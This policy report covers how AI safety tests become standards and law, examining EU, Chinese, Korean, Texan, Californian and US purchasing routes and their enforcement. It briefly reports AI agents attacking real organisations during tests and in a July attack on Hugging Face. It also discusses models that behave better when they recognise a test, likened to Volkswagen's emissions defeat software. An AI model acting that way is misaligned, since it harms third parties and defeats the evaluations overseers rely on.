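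While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The British test later supported OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models this rating, so it probably confirmed the company's judgement more than it changed it. Confirmation is still useful because a company might exaggerate a model's power to impress investors, and a government tester has no such motive.

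Effects on policy are easier to document, because politicians and officials often name their sources. Burnham read from the institute's letter on the day he announced his Cabinet committee on AI, though he had other reasons to act. The NCSC's reaction to Zero Energy is easier to trace to a single test. After the result came out on 1 December, the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin reported. It is too early to know how many have done so.

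## Writing a safety standard from test results

A report on GPT-6.2 Astra is of limited use to a company about to release a different model, because the company's engineers can't use the report to run the same test. Turning a test into a standard that other laboratories can follow usually takes years, and an institute controls only the early stages.

### From one laboratory to a published standard

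| Stage | What happens | The institute's part |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable procedure | Testers write down the tasks, tools, computing limit and scoring | Decides alone |
| Trials elsewhere | Other laboratories run the procedure on the same model | Organises them or takes part |
| Draft guideline | The institute publishes the procedure as advice | Decides alone |
| Public comment | Companies, researchers and campaigners send objections | Decides which to accept |
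| Consensus | A committee of a standards body rewrites the text and votes on it | One voice among many |
| Publication | The standards body issues the standard | None |
| Revision | The committee reviews the text every few years | One voice, with new test results to offer |

A written procedure has to cover decisions that the original team made out of habit, such as whether a hacking test run that ends in a software crash counts as a failure. Its writers usually can't tell what they have left out until somebody else tries to follow it.

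Suppose six laboratories each test the same model on 100 hacking tasks drawn at random from a large pool, and the model's true success rate is 30%. By chance alone, their scores would vary with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 10 points, the laboratories are probably running the test differently. The variances of independent sources add, so differences in method account for a standard deviation of about √(10² − 4.6²), or 9 points. Under a rule that fails any model scoring 40% or more, a laboratory would then fail this model about one time in six, compared with one in 50 from chance alone. Whoever writes the standard has to find the cause, which may be as small as one laboratory restarting crashed runs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran into this problem in its first joint exercise.

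The American centre has taken a guide to automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, through the next two stages. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft and a 60-day public comment period on 30 January 2026. The draft drew on the centre's tests of frontier models, and the centre asked readers which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging. Civil rights groups praised the effort in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it. But the centre did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may struggle to see whose objections changed the text. An institute could avoid suspicion by publishing each comment with the institute's reply.

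The institute loses control of the text when it goes to a standards body. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group, so a determined minority can hold up a draft for months. At ISO, the largest international body, each country has one vote. A draft generally needs support from two thirds of the countries on the committee, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The British institute therefore has to persuade a national committee that includes companies, and Britain then has to persuade enough other countries.

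The institute can gain influence over a standard by writing the first draft, because a committee that starts from a complete text tends to argue about its details and leave the structure alone. In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project to produce "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it writes with outside help and then passes to standards bodies (NIST, 2025). Iyer reports a similar international proposal, which would combine the institutes' technical work with the wider legitimacy of slower multilateral organisations.

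### Managing a company and measuring a model

The term "safety standard" is used for very different kinds of document. In the car example, a measurement standard specifies the barrier, the speed and the dummy, while the limit of 63 millimetres defines an acceptable result. A management standard would apply to the manufacturer instead, and might require it to put someone in charge of crash safety and record that person's decisions.

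The best-known management documents for AI are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023. NIST's framework groups its advice under four headings: govern (set policies and assign responsibilities), map (work out how people will use a system and whom it could hurt), measure (assess those risks) and manage (deal with the most important ones). NIST's *Super intelligence* page lists a version of the framework for critical infrastructure, which was still a concept note in September 2026.

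ISO/IEC 42001 contains firmer requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard covers how a company is run and sets no test for how a model behaves, so Anthropic's certificate could not have shown whether Mythos 5 would attack real organisations during a test, as it did in July 2026.

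The best current example for measurement is probably *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network wrote this guide for private testers and based much of it on NIST's draft. It covers tests marked by a program or another AI model. The guide advises testers to record the exact model version, the company that served it and all the settings. It also advises them to compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a sample of answers, and to report the uncertainty in the final score.

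The guide does not cover how to interpret that score. No standards body appears to have published an acceptable level for any dangerous ability in a frontier model. AI therefore has test procedures, at least for simple tests, but no equivalent of the 63-millimetre limit used in car crash tests.

### Could an inspector find a breach?

One clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and to keep a record of the results. An inspector could find some breaches within an hour. If a company planned an assessment every January and has no record of one for 2026, it has broken the clause. If it replaced its model in June without a new assessment, the inspector would have to decide whether the change was significant, which is harder but still possible. But the company chooses the intervals and its own criteria for acceptable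 risk, so it could record a serious danger, accept it and still comply with this clause.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though not a formal standard, has a clear clause and a vague one almost side by side. Developers must assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An inspector could ask who holds each of them. Developers must also promote a "healthy risk culture", and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show whether they had. Even the clearer clause needed explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification, and it supplies a detailed checklist.

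The measurement guide has a clause that is easier to check. Testers often adjust their instructions to a model until it performs well, and if they then report its score on the same questions, they exaggerate its ability. The guide therefore tells them to divide the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting the test and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, a tester might use five, 150 and 45. An inspector could compare the three lists, and any question that appeared on two of them would be a breach. The test logs, which the guide tells testers to keep and label, would also show whether anyone had run the final set early, but not whether a tester had read it.

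The guide's clause is a recommendation because it uses "should", whereas standards bodies use "shall" for requirements. The guide also describes its percentages as a rule of thumb. A committee could change "should" to "shall", which would make the clause binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. A small firm with only 40 questions would then object that ten are too few for a useful final score. The committee might add "where practicable" to satisfy the firm, but an inspector who found an overlap would then have to argue about what was practicable.

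Committees can catch this kind of damage before publication by giving two inspectors the draft standard and the same company files. If the inspectors disagree on whether the company complied, the clause needs more work. If the committee can't think of a company that would fail, the standard is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour.

### The European timetable

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are making the largest attempt to write AI standards, through JTC 21, a committee they set up in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications.

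| Step | Planned date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025, then end of 2026 | One published that month, the rest in development |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
| Standards for general-purpose models | None | Commission had not yet requested any |

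The first standard arrived 18 months after the original deadline. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules themselves, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The August 2025 deadline was probably never realistic. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026, yet the Commission's revised request in June still set an August deadline.

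In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to complete six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry, in which national members and others comment, went well. The committee would deal with any remaining comments in the next version. These measures sped up the work but disadvantaged people who raise a problem late, including those who hear of a draft only when it becomes public.

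EN 18286, the standard that appeared in October 2026, covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. It announced the listing of EN 18286 on 19 October, as reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. A management standard probably came first because the standards the Commission had also requested on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity require a committee to agree on what to measure as well as on who keeps the records.

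None of these standards is for frontier models as such. For those, the Commission points developers to its code of practice.

### Why the standards come late or vague

The delay is only partly due to AI. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the committee closely, notes that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some of their cybersecurity duties until 2025. Standards are slow enough in general that a government is being optimistic if it expects one for AI within two years of requesting it.

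According to Smith, the committee's particular difficulty is that the EU wants standards where no accepted practice exists. The American centre has a similar problem. In a list of open questions about measurement, NIST observed that some published results omit error bars and that many tests have no human score for comparison. The international guide doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards or a model's tendencies, or studies of how much a model helps people, so it omits most of the work the safety institutes are known for. Members of the network were still raising open questions about testing agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

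The gaps are slowly filling. In August NIST published a draft framework for building evaluations to suit particular applications (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026)), and in November it opened the draft on uplift for comment (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Both are at or just past the comment stage and still have to go through the slow work of a standards committee.

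AI models also change faster than cement, so a test can become outdated while a committee is still debating the standard. A committee that had chosen The Last Ones as its hacking test in January 2026, when no model had completed it, would have seen a model do so in April, long before the first vote. A better standard would keep the parts that change slowly in its main text, such as how to separate the questions and report uncertainty, and put the tasks in an annex that a smaller group could replace every six months. But that group would then have much of the real power, because easy tasks would make the standard weak.

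Companies have a lot of influence in these committees, partly because they can afford to attend. An expert who spends a quarter of their time on one standard for three years costs $150,000, based on the worked budget's assumption of $200,000 a year per post. A patients' group would struggle to fund that for one committee, let alone the ten that a large developer can fund at once. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that just over half of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies.

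Company engineers know more than anyone about how AI systems fail, so their involvement in writing a standard is not sinister in itself. But it encourages vagueness, because rival companies with different practices can most easily agree on a clause that all of them already satisfy.

The committee's methods have also caused disputes. In an article for the AI Standards Hub, Smith described heated debates among the committee's hundreds of experts over participation rules, working methods and governance. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined a complaint about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts. On 27 November 2026 she called on the Commission to make the drafting more open (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). More openness would help outsiders see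 who asked for a clause to be weakened, though it may slow the work further.

The last cause of delay is disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, which better measurement would not remove. Two experts can agree that a model succeeds in 30% of attacks and still disagree about whether anyone should sell it. A committee that can't resolve such a disagreement tends to write a vague word like "appropriate" into the standard instead of a specific limit.

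### Who should set the threshold?

NIST states that its risk management framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the criteria to each organisation. So companies often decide for themselves, as OpenAI did when it defined the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

People who regard thresholds as a technical matter want experts to decide instead. A limit such as five successes in 20 means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks, the computing budget or how real attackers work. Experts can also revise a limit quickly when models improve. Experts with secure posts are also less likely than a minister to relax the limit when a developer announces a new data centre.

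The opposing view is that setting a threshold determines who bears a risk and who profits from it, and security engineers have no special knowledge of how to make that choice. Voters can remove a government that accepted too much risk, but not a standards committee. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung came closer to this view in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They recommended that companies define thresholds for now, but thought regulators were ultimately the most appropriate bodies to do so.

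Britain dealt with a similar question about nuclear power. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the Health and Safety Executive published the levels of risk it considered tolerable, which it revised in 1992. It put the upper limit for a member of the public at a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and regarded one in a million as broadly acceptable. Experts proposed the figures, but openly and in terms that members of Parliament and people living near a reactor could dispute.

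The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers. One is the amount of harm the public will accept, which is a political choice. The other is the test score that corresponds to that amount of harm, which is mostly a technical estimate. Britain divides monetary policy in roughly this way. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it.

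In the earlier hospital example, the staff linked six successes in 20 attempts to 50 more criminal groups and 0.5 extra shutdowns a year. If Parliament will accept only one extra shutdown in ten years, or 0.1 a year, and extra shutdowns rise in proportion to the test score, the limit is 6 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 successes, which in practice means one in 20. If the staff had estimated 25 groups instead of 50, the limit would double to 2.4, or two in 20 in practice.

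A technical guess can therefore double the limit without any change in what Parliament decided. This weakens the division between politics and expertise, but the division is still useful because outside experts can challenge the institute's guess, and the staff can change the score when better evidence arrives, without asking Parliament to vote again on how many hospital shutdowns are tolerable.

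The main practical objection is that politicians don't want to state such a figure, because opponents will quote it after the next disaster. An institute can make the choice harder to avoid by publishing several options, such as one extra shutdown every two years or one every 20 years, with the test score and the cost of safeguards for each. If a minister still refuses to choose, the committee will probably write "appropriate" in the standard instead of a number, and each company will decide how many shutdowns that allows.

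## Making a recommended standard legally binding

A recommended standard has no force on its own, however precise it is, but governments have found at least five ways to give it some. They can accept compliance with it as proof that a company has met a broader legal duty, reissue it as a compulsory standard, or have a ministry write it into decrees. They can also reward companies for what they already do voluntarily or make it public, or refuse to buy from companies that don't comply. The choice matters most when a company and an official disagree, because it largely determines which of them has to prove the case.

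### Following a standard as proof

The European Union has regulated many products in this way since the 1980s. As *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains, legislators write only the essential requirements, and industry experts supply the detail in voluntary standards. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". "Appropriate" is deliberately vague, and a committee is supposed to define it in terms an inspector can check.

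Article 40 of the EU AI Act gives companies a reason to follow the committee's text. It applies to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a high-risk system or a general-purpose model conforms to one of these standards, the authorities must presume that it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. This presumption of conformity does not extend to other requirements, so conforming to a standard on accuracy creates no presumption about cybersecurity.

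Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a future standard calls for testing the software on 2,000 past applications and reporting the error rates for men and women separately. If the company does this and keeps the records, an authority that still thinks the software is too inaccurate has to show why. A competitor may legally use a different test, but it has to convince the authority that its method is good enough.

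Following the standard can also save a company the cost of an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, deals with products such as toys that already have their own safety laws. Some of those laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it has followed the relevant standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do this only if it has also followed AI standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Following the voluntary standard may be the only option a small toymaker can afford.

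This gives a committee with many industry members a good deal of legal influence. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two nonprofits had brought the case to get free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety.

For high-risk AI, the presumption is mostly not yet in effect, because most of the standards are late and the EU has postponed the duties. If the committee fails to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own common specifications, with the same legal effect. That threat may encourage the committee to finish, though the Commission would need the same scarce experts to write the specifications.

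### A code of practice in the meantime

The EU couldn't wait this long for a standard on general-purpose models, because their developers have had legal duties since August 2025. Article 55.2 of the AI Act lets developers of the most advanced models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that follows neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

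Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. It was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after its legal deadline, a much shorter delay than for the harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models.

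The Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code adds specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. A signatory that takes eight days to report a breach has therefore broken its commitment, while a developer that hasn't signed could argue that eight days was not an undue delay, but would have to persuade the Commission.

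The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. In the July amendment, the European Union stated that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. In practice the difference may be small, since the Commission has publicly found the code adequate and would lose credibility if it punished a company for following it carefully. But a company that followed a harmonised standard would have a stronger argument in court.

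The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now only has to assess the code and publish its opinion. It can still write common rules for all developers under Article 56 of the EU AI Act if the AI Office decides that the code is inadequate, which gives companies that prefer the code a reason to keep it credible.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list, nor is DeepSeek or any other leading Chinese developer. But signing may matter less than it seems. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, concluded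 from them that the office expects a company either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, the office is judging all developers against the voluntary code, whether or not they have signed it.

Much of the detail still depends on the companies. The code requires each signatory to describe in its own safety framework who is responsible for risk, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing. The European Commission report on these commitments had to interpret them through their wording, context and purpose, much as a court interprets a statute, and it drew on practices from other dangerous industries. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most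 demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results. An institute with good testers could help verify the test results.

### China's two classes of standard

China can make the standard itself compulsory. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the country has mandatory and recommended national standards, and the same body issues both. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB, short for the Chinese for "national standard". Recommended ones have the prefix GB/T, and companies can normally ignore them.

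Until 2020, China's main safety tests for electric car batteries were in two recommended standards. The government then revised and combined them into GB 38031, which became compulsory in January 2021. It required the car to warn passengers at least five minutes before an overheating battery endangered them. Under a stricter edition, in force since July 2026, the battery must not catch fire or explode during the test. The government could tighten the rule because manufacturers had spent years learning to build better batteries and test them.

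The rules for labelling AI-generated content took a slightly different path. The national cybersecurity standards committee first issued them in August 2023 as a practice guide, which had even less authority than a GB/T standard. The committee then prepared a mandatory standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 45438-2025* (2025), issued on 28 February 2025. Two weeks later four government agencies announced the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which create the legal duty to label. Both took effect on 1 September, as Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains.

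The labelling rules require a visible or audible label for people and a hidden one in the file's metadata for computers. Under the standard, the letters in an image's label must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, and a video must show its label for at least two seconds. An audio clip can use a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

Online platforms must check for these labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging a label, or supplying tools to do so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025). An inspector can check whether an image on a company's service is labelled without debating what is "appropriate".

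The EU has dealt with the same problem through a general duty and a voluntary code. It has required a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add one. More than 180 organisations have signed the code, which explains how to comply, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. OpenAI, one of the signatories, combines signed records of a file's origin with an invisible watermark. A European company that invents a better watermark can switch to it at once, whereas a Chinese company would still have to add the prescribed label until the government revised the standard.

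Labels suit a mandatory standard because they are easy to measure. A mandatory limit on hacking ability would be much riskier, since testers still disagree on how much computing to allow.

China also shows that a recommended standard can be compulsory in practice. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have to register them with the internet regulator, and officials have judged applications against a technical document from 2024 that later became a GB/T standard. The document requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of them. Many of these questions concern politically forbidden content, so a rule's precision doesn't show that its purpose is good.

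### A South Korean safety duty, from statute to fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets duties and leaves most of the detail to the government. Under Article 32, operators of the most powerful AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The duty applies to systems whose training computation exceeds a threshold, which the Act leaves to a presidential decree.

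The Ministry of Science and ICT consulted on the decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Two days later it announced that it would keep the text largely as drafted, and refused to suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

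The threshold is 10²⁶ calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach the threshold with about 560 billion parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and the same training data would fall just below it, although the two might be equally good at hacking. The threshold also doesn't count the computing a model uses after training, which made a large difference in the British institute's hacking tests.

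A system has to meet criteria based on risk as well as the computation test, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. When the safety duty took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model anywhere qualified, as Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported. The research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI used well over 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, so the government was probably relying on the risk criteria or didn't accept the estimate.

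A ministerial notice, which ranks below the decree, covers how to carry out the duty, including how to assess risks and how quickly to report incidents. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, when the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to postpone it until the government had finished revising the Act. In the meantime, companies have had a non-binding guideline on advanced AI safety. If the ministry wants its safety institute's tests to bind companies, this notice is the obvious place for them, because it can be much more detailed than the Act and a minister can revise it without a vote in the National Assembly.

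The penalty under Korea's AI Framework Act is very small. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,300): failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative when a large foreign business needs one, and ignoring an order to correct a violation. It does not list neglecting the safety duty as a ground.

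Suppose a company trains a model that clearly qualifies and never assesses its risks. The ministry has to investigate and then order the company to do the assessment. The company pays a penalty only if it refuses, and that penalty is at most $20,300, about a quarter of what one full hacking test costs in the worked budget.

For now the ministry is unlikely even to investigate. It has promised a grace period of at least a year, which runs until late January 2027 at the earliest. According to Shin & Kim, the grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

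Civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", while companies argued that it would harm their competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). On the safety duty, the evidence so far supports the civil society groups. But the law now lets the government lower the threshold or tighten the instructions fairly quickly, and only changing the fine requires a new act.

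### A defence in Texas and a promise in California

American states have built laws on what companies already do voluntarily, and Texas and California do so in opposite ways.

Texas makes compliance with a recognised standard part of a legal defence. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or violate constitutional rights. The state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't put right. But a company is not liable if it finds the violation through its own internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework.

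The company must show that it "substantially" followed NIST's guidance, which is open to dispute, especially because a company can follow much of that guidance well or badly. The defence is also less useful than it looks, because the Act mostly punishes intentional harm and a company that follows NIST in good faith is unlikely to intend any. It would be more useful in a state that made companies liable for carelessness.

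The Texan law refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, so it stays up to date without a vote. This is useful because the state's legislature normally meets only every other year. But federal officials can also change who has a defence in Texas when they revise the guidance, perhaps without considering that effect.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it uses national and international standards, at what thresholds it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and what it does when a model reaches them. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

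The law requires the developer to follow its own framework, though it doesn't set the thresholds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a developer writes that it will test every new model for hacking ability with the safeguards off, but then releases one after testing it only with the safeguards on. California would only have to compare the framework with the test records, without proving that the model was dangerous.

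The weakness of this approach is that a developer can promise less in its framework. "We will test every model with the safeguards off" is enforceable, but "we take a risk-based approach to testing" hardly is. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of an important change. The main protection is publicity, since journalists and rival companies can compare the two versions. An institute could help by publishing a template framework with clauses an inspector can check, so that vague clauses in developers' frameworks stand out.

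Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included a national version in their large AI bill, which Congress has not passed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their draft uses the same $500 million limit and a similar definition of catastrophe, but raises the maximum penalty to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. A document from Trahan's office describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning in practice that the federal version would replace them.

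### Refusing to buy

A government can also make a standard binding on its suppliers by writing it into purchasing contracts. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts must include these terms, and if a company loses its contract for breaking them, it can be charged for the removal of its model. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance that December. A president can impose such terms within months and without a vote in Congress.

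Purchasing rules can be fast, but they can also be as vague as any ethics principle. For example, there is no accepted test for ideological neutrality in a chatbot, so an agency could probably find evidence of bias if it dislikes the supplier and none if it likes them. A purchasing rule can also serve a government's political aims as easily as safety.

Encryption is a better example of government purchasing based on a technical standard. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use products that meet FIPS 140, a NIST standard. An independent laboratory tests each product, and a joint American and Canadian programme checks the result and issues a certificate. The law doesn't require private customers to demand the certificate, but many manufacturers get one so they can sell to the government.

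This scheme's slow certification would be a bigger problem for AI. Certificates have often taken more than a year, and a manufacturer that fixes a fault while waiting may end up with a certified old version and a safer, uncertified new one. OpenAI released several leading models in 2026 alone, so a buyer that insisted on a year-long review would always be using an outdated model. The test would have to take days and cover only what changed.

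South Korea has chosen a milder form. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a draft decree that would create an official check for AI products that public bodies should consider first when they buy. The ministry planned to bring the decree into force on 21 July 2026. Other products can still compete. This is easier on small companies, but a company that expects to win contracts without the check has little reason to apply for it.

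### The routes compared

| Route | Speed | Precision | Ease of revision | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard as proof (EU) | Slow: years for the law, then years for the standards | High where a standard exists, low until then | Moderate: the committee rewrites and the Commission lists the text again | The authority, if the company followed the standard; otherwise the company |
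| Mandatory standard (China) | Fast: about six months from issue to force for labels | Very high | Moderate: officials can act alone, but every company must change at once | The inspector, who only has to find a departure from the text |
| Statute, decree and notice (South Korea) | Moderate: 13 months from vote to force, longer for the notice | Exact on computation, looser on risk | Easy for the decree and notice, hard for the fine | The company submits its results; the ministry must find a violation |
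| Defence for following NIST (Texas) | Fast, because the guidance already exists | Low | Automatic when NIST publishes a new version | The company |
| Published framework (California) | Fast: about three months from signature to force | As high or low as each developer chooses | Very easy, and the developer does it | The state, using the developer's own words |
| Purchasing rule (United States) | Months | Depends on the contract | Easy for new contracts | The seller |

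The burden of proof matters more for AI than for most products because the developer has nearly all the evidence. A ministry that must prove a model dangerous needs the model, the test records and a good laboratory. If the developer must prove the model safe enough, the ministry needs only enough expertise to recognise a weak argument. A country with a dozen testers should therefore prefer a rule that makes the developer produce the evidence.

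A government can also combine the routes. It could first require the standard in its own purchases, which needs little new legislation, and learn which clauses cause disputes. Once those clauses are fixed, a ministry could issue a notice that makes the standard binding on everyone.

### Whether to bind companies now

In a letter of 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged the US Senate to act quickly. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, several AI safety groups and five individuals. They ask that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also ask that independent evaluation of the most advanced models be mandatory, including before companies use them internally, and that federal law be a minimum that states can exceed.

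The letter's main argument is that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". It cites that summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts, and complains that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the case for outside checks, since OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack from the victim. But the letter does not specify which agency should write the standards or what they should measure.

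The argument for waiting starts from that gap. ITIF criticises the South Korean Act for "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight, and in the Korean edition of its report it argues that computing thresholds and labelling duties will probably add paperwork without making companies more accountable. Hacking tests partly support this argument. If lawmakers had set a limit for these tests in early 2026, they might have allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, as the British institute then did, and the legally required tests would now greatly understate what models can do. Companies would also have a reason to train their models to pass those particular tests.

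AI models that behave better when they recognise a test could pass it and still break a legal limit in use, even if nobody intended them to. Something similar happened with European cars. For about 20 years the EU measured exhaust fumes with a gentle laboratory drive that manufacturers knew in advance. Many diesel cars passed and then emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen even installed software that detected the test and cleaned up the exhaust only while it was running.

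But the diesel scandal also shows why a flawed limit can be better than none. Because the limit was law, Volkswagen's software was illegal, and the company paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. Under a voluntary standard, it would mostly have suffered embarrassment. The EU then replaced the laboratory test and added measurements on real roads, but it should have done so much sooner.

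The disagreement is easier to settle one duty at a time. Congress could now impose a duty to report a serious incident within five days and a duty to let independent testers examine a model before release, because neither depends on a good measure of hacking ability. Both would produce the evidence needed for better measurements. A numerical limit on what a model may do should wait until several laboratories get similar results from the same test. Even then, it belongs in a schedule that officials must review every six or 12 months. If they miss a review, the old limit should stay in force so that opponents can't abolish it by causing a delay.

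The EU's experience supports this order. The EU had to postpone the rules that depended on missing standards. Its duties for general-purpose models, which rely more on documents, reports and each developer's own risk assessment, took effect on time.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, as Uuk notes. Congress will therefore probably be more receptive to the letter's demands in January than it was in September. The third demand may be the most important for measurement. The House draft would override state law for three years, and if Congress did that and adopted a bad test, no state could try a better one during that time. If federal law set only a minimum, California could require a harder test, and Congress could adopt that test if it worked.

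## Checking compliance and acting on violations

A binding rule achieves little if nobody checks whether companies obey it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) draws this lesson from British factories. Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills had little effect because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government appointed inspectors, though at first only four for thousands of mills.

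To enforce a rule on AI, an authority must be able to find out when a company breaks it. It also needs the legal right to act, a remedy that works, and some leverage over the company, which in most countries will be foreign.

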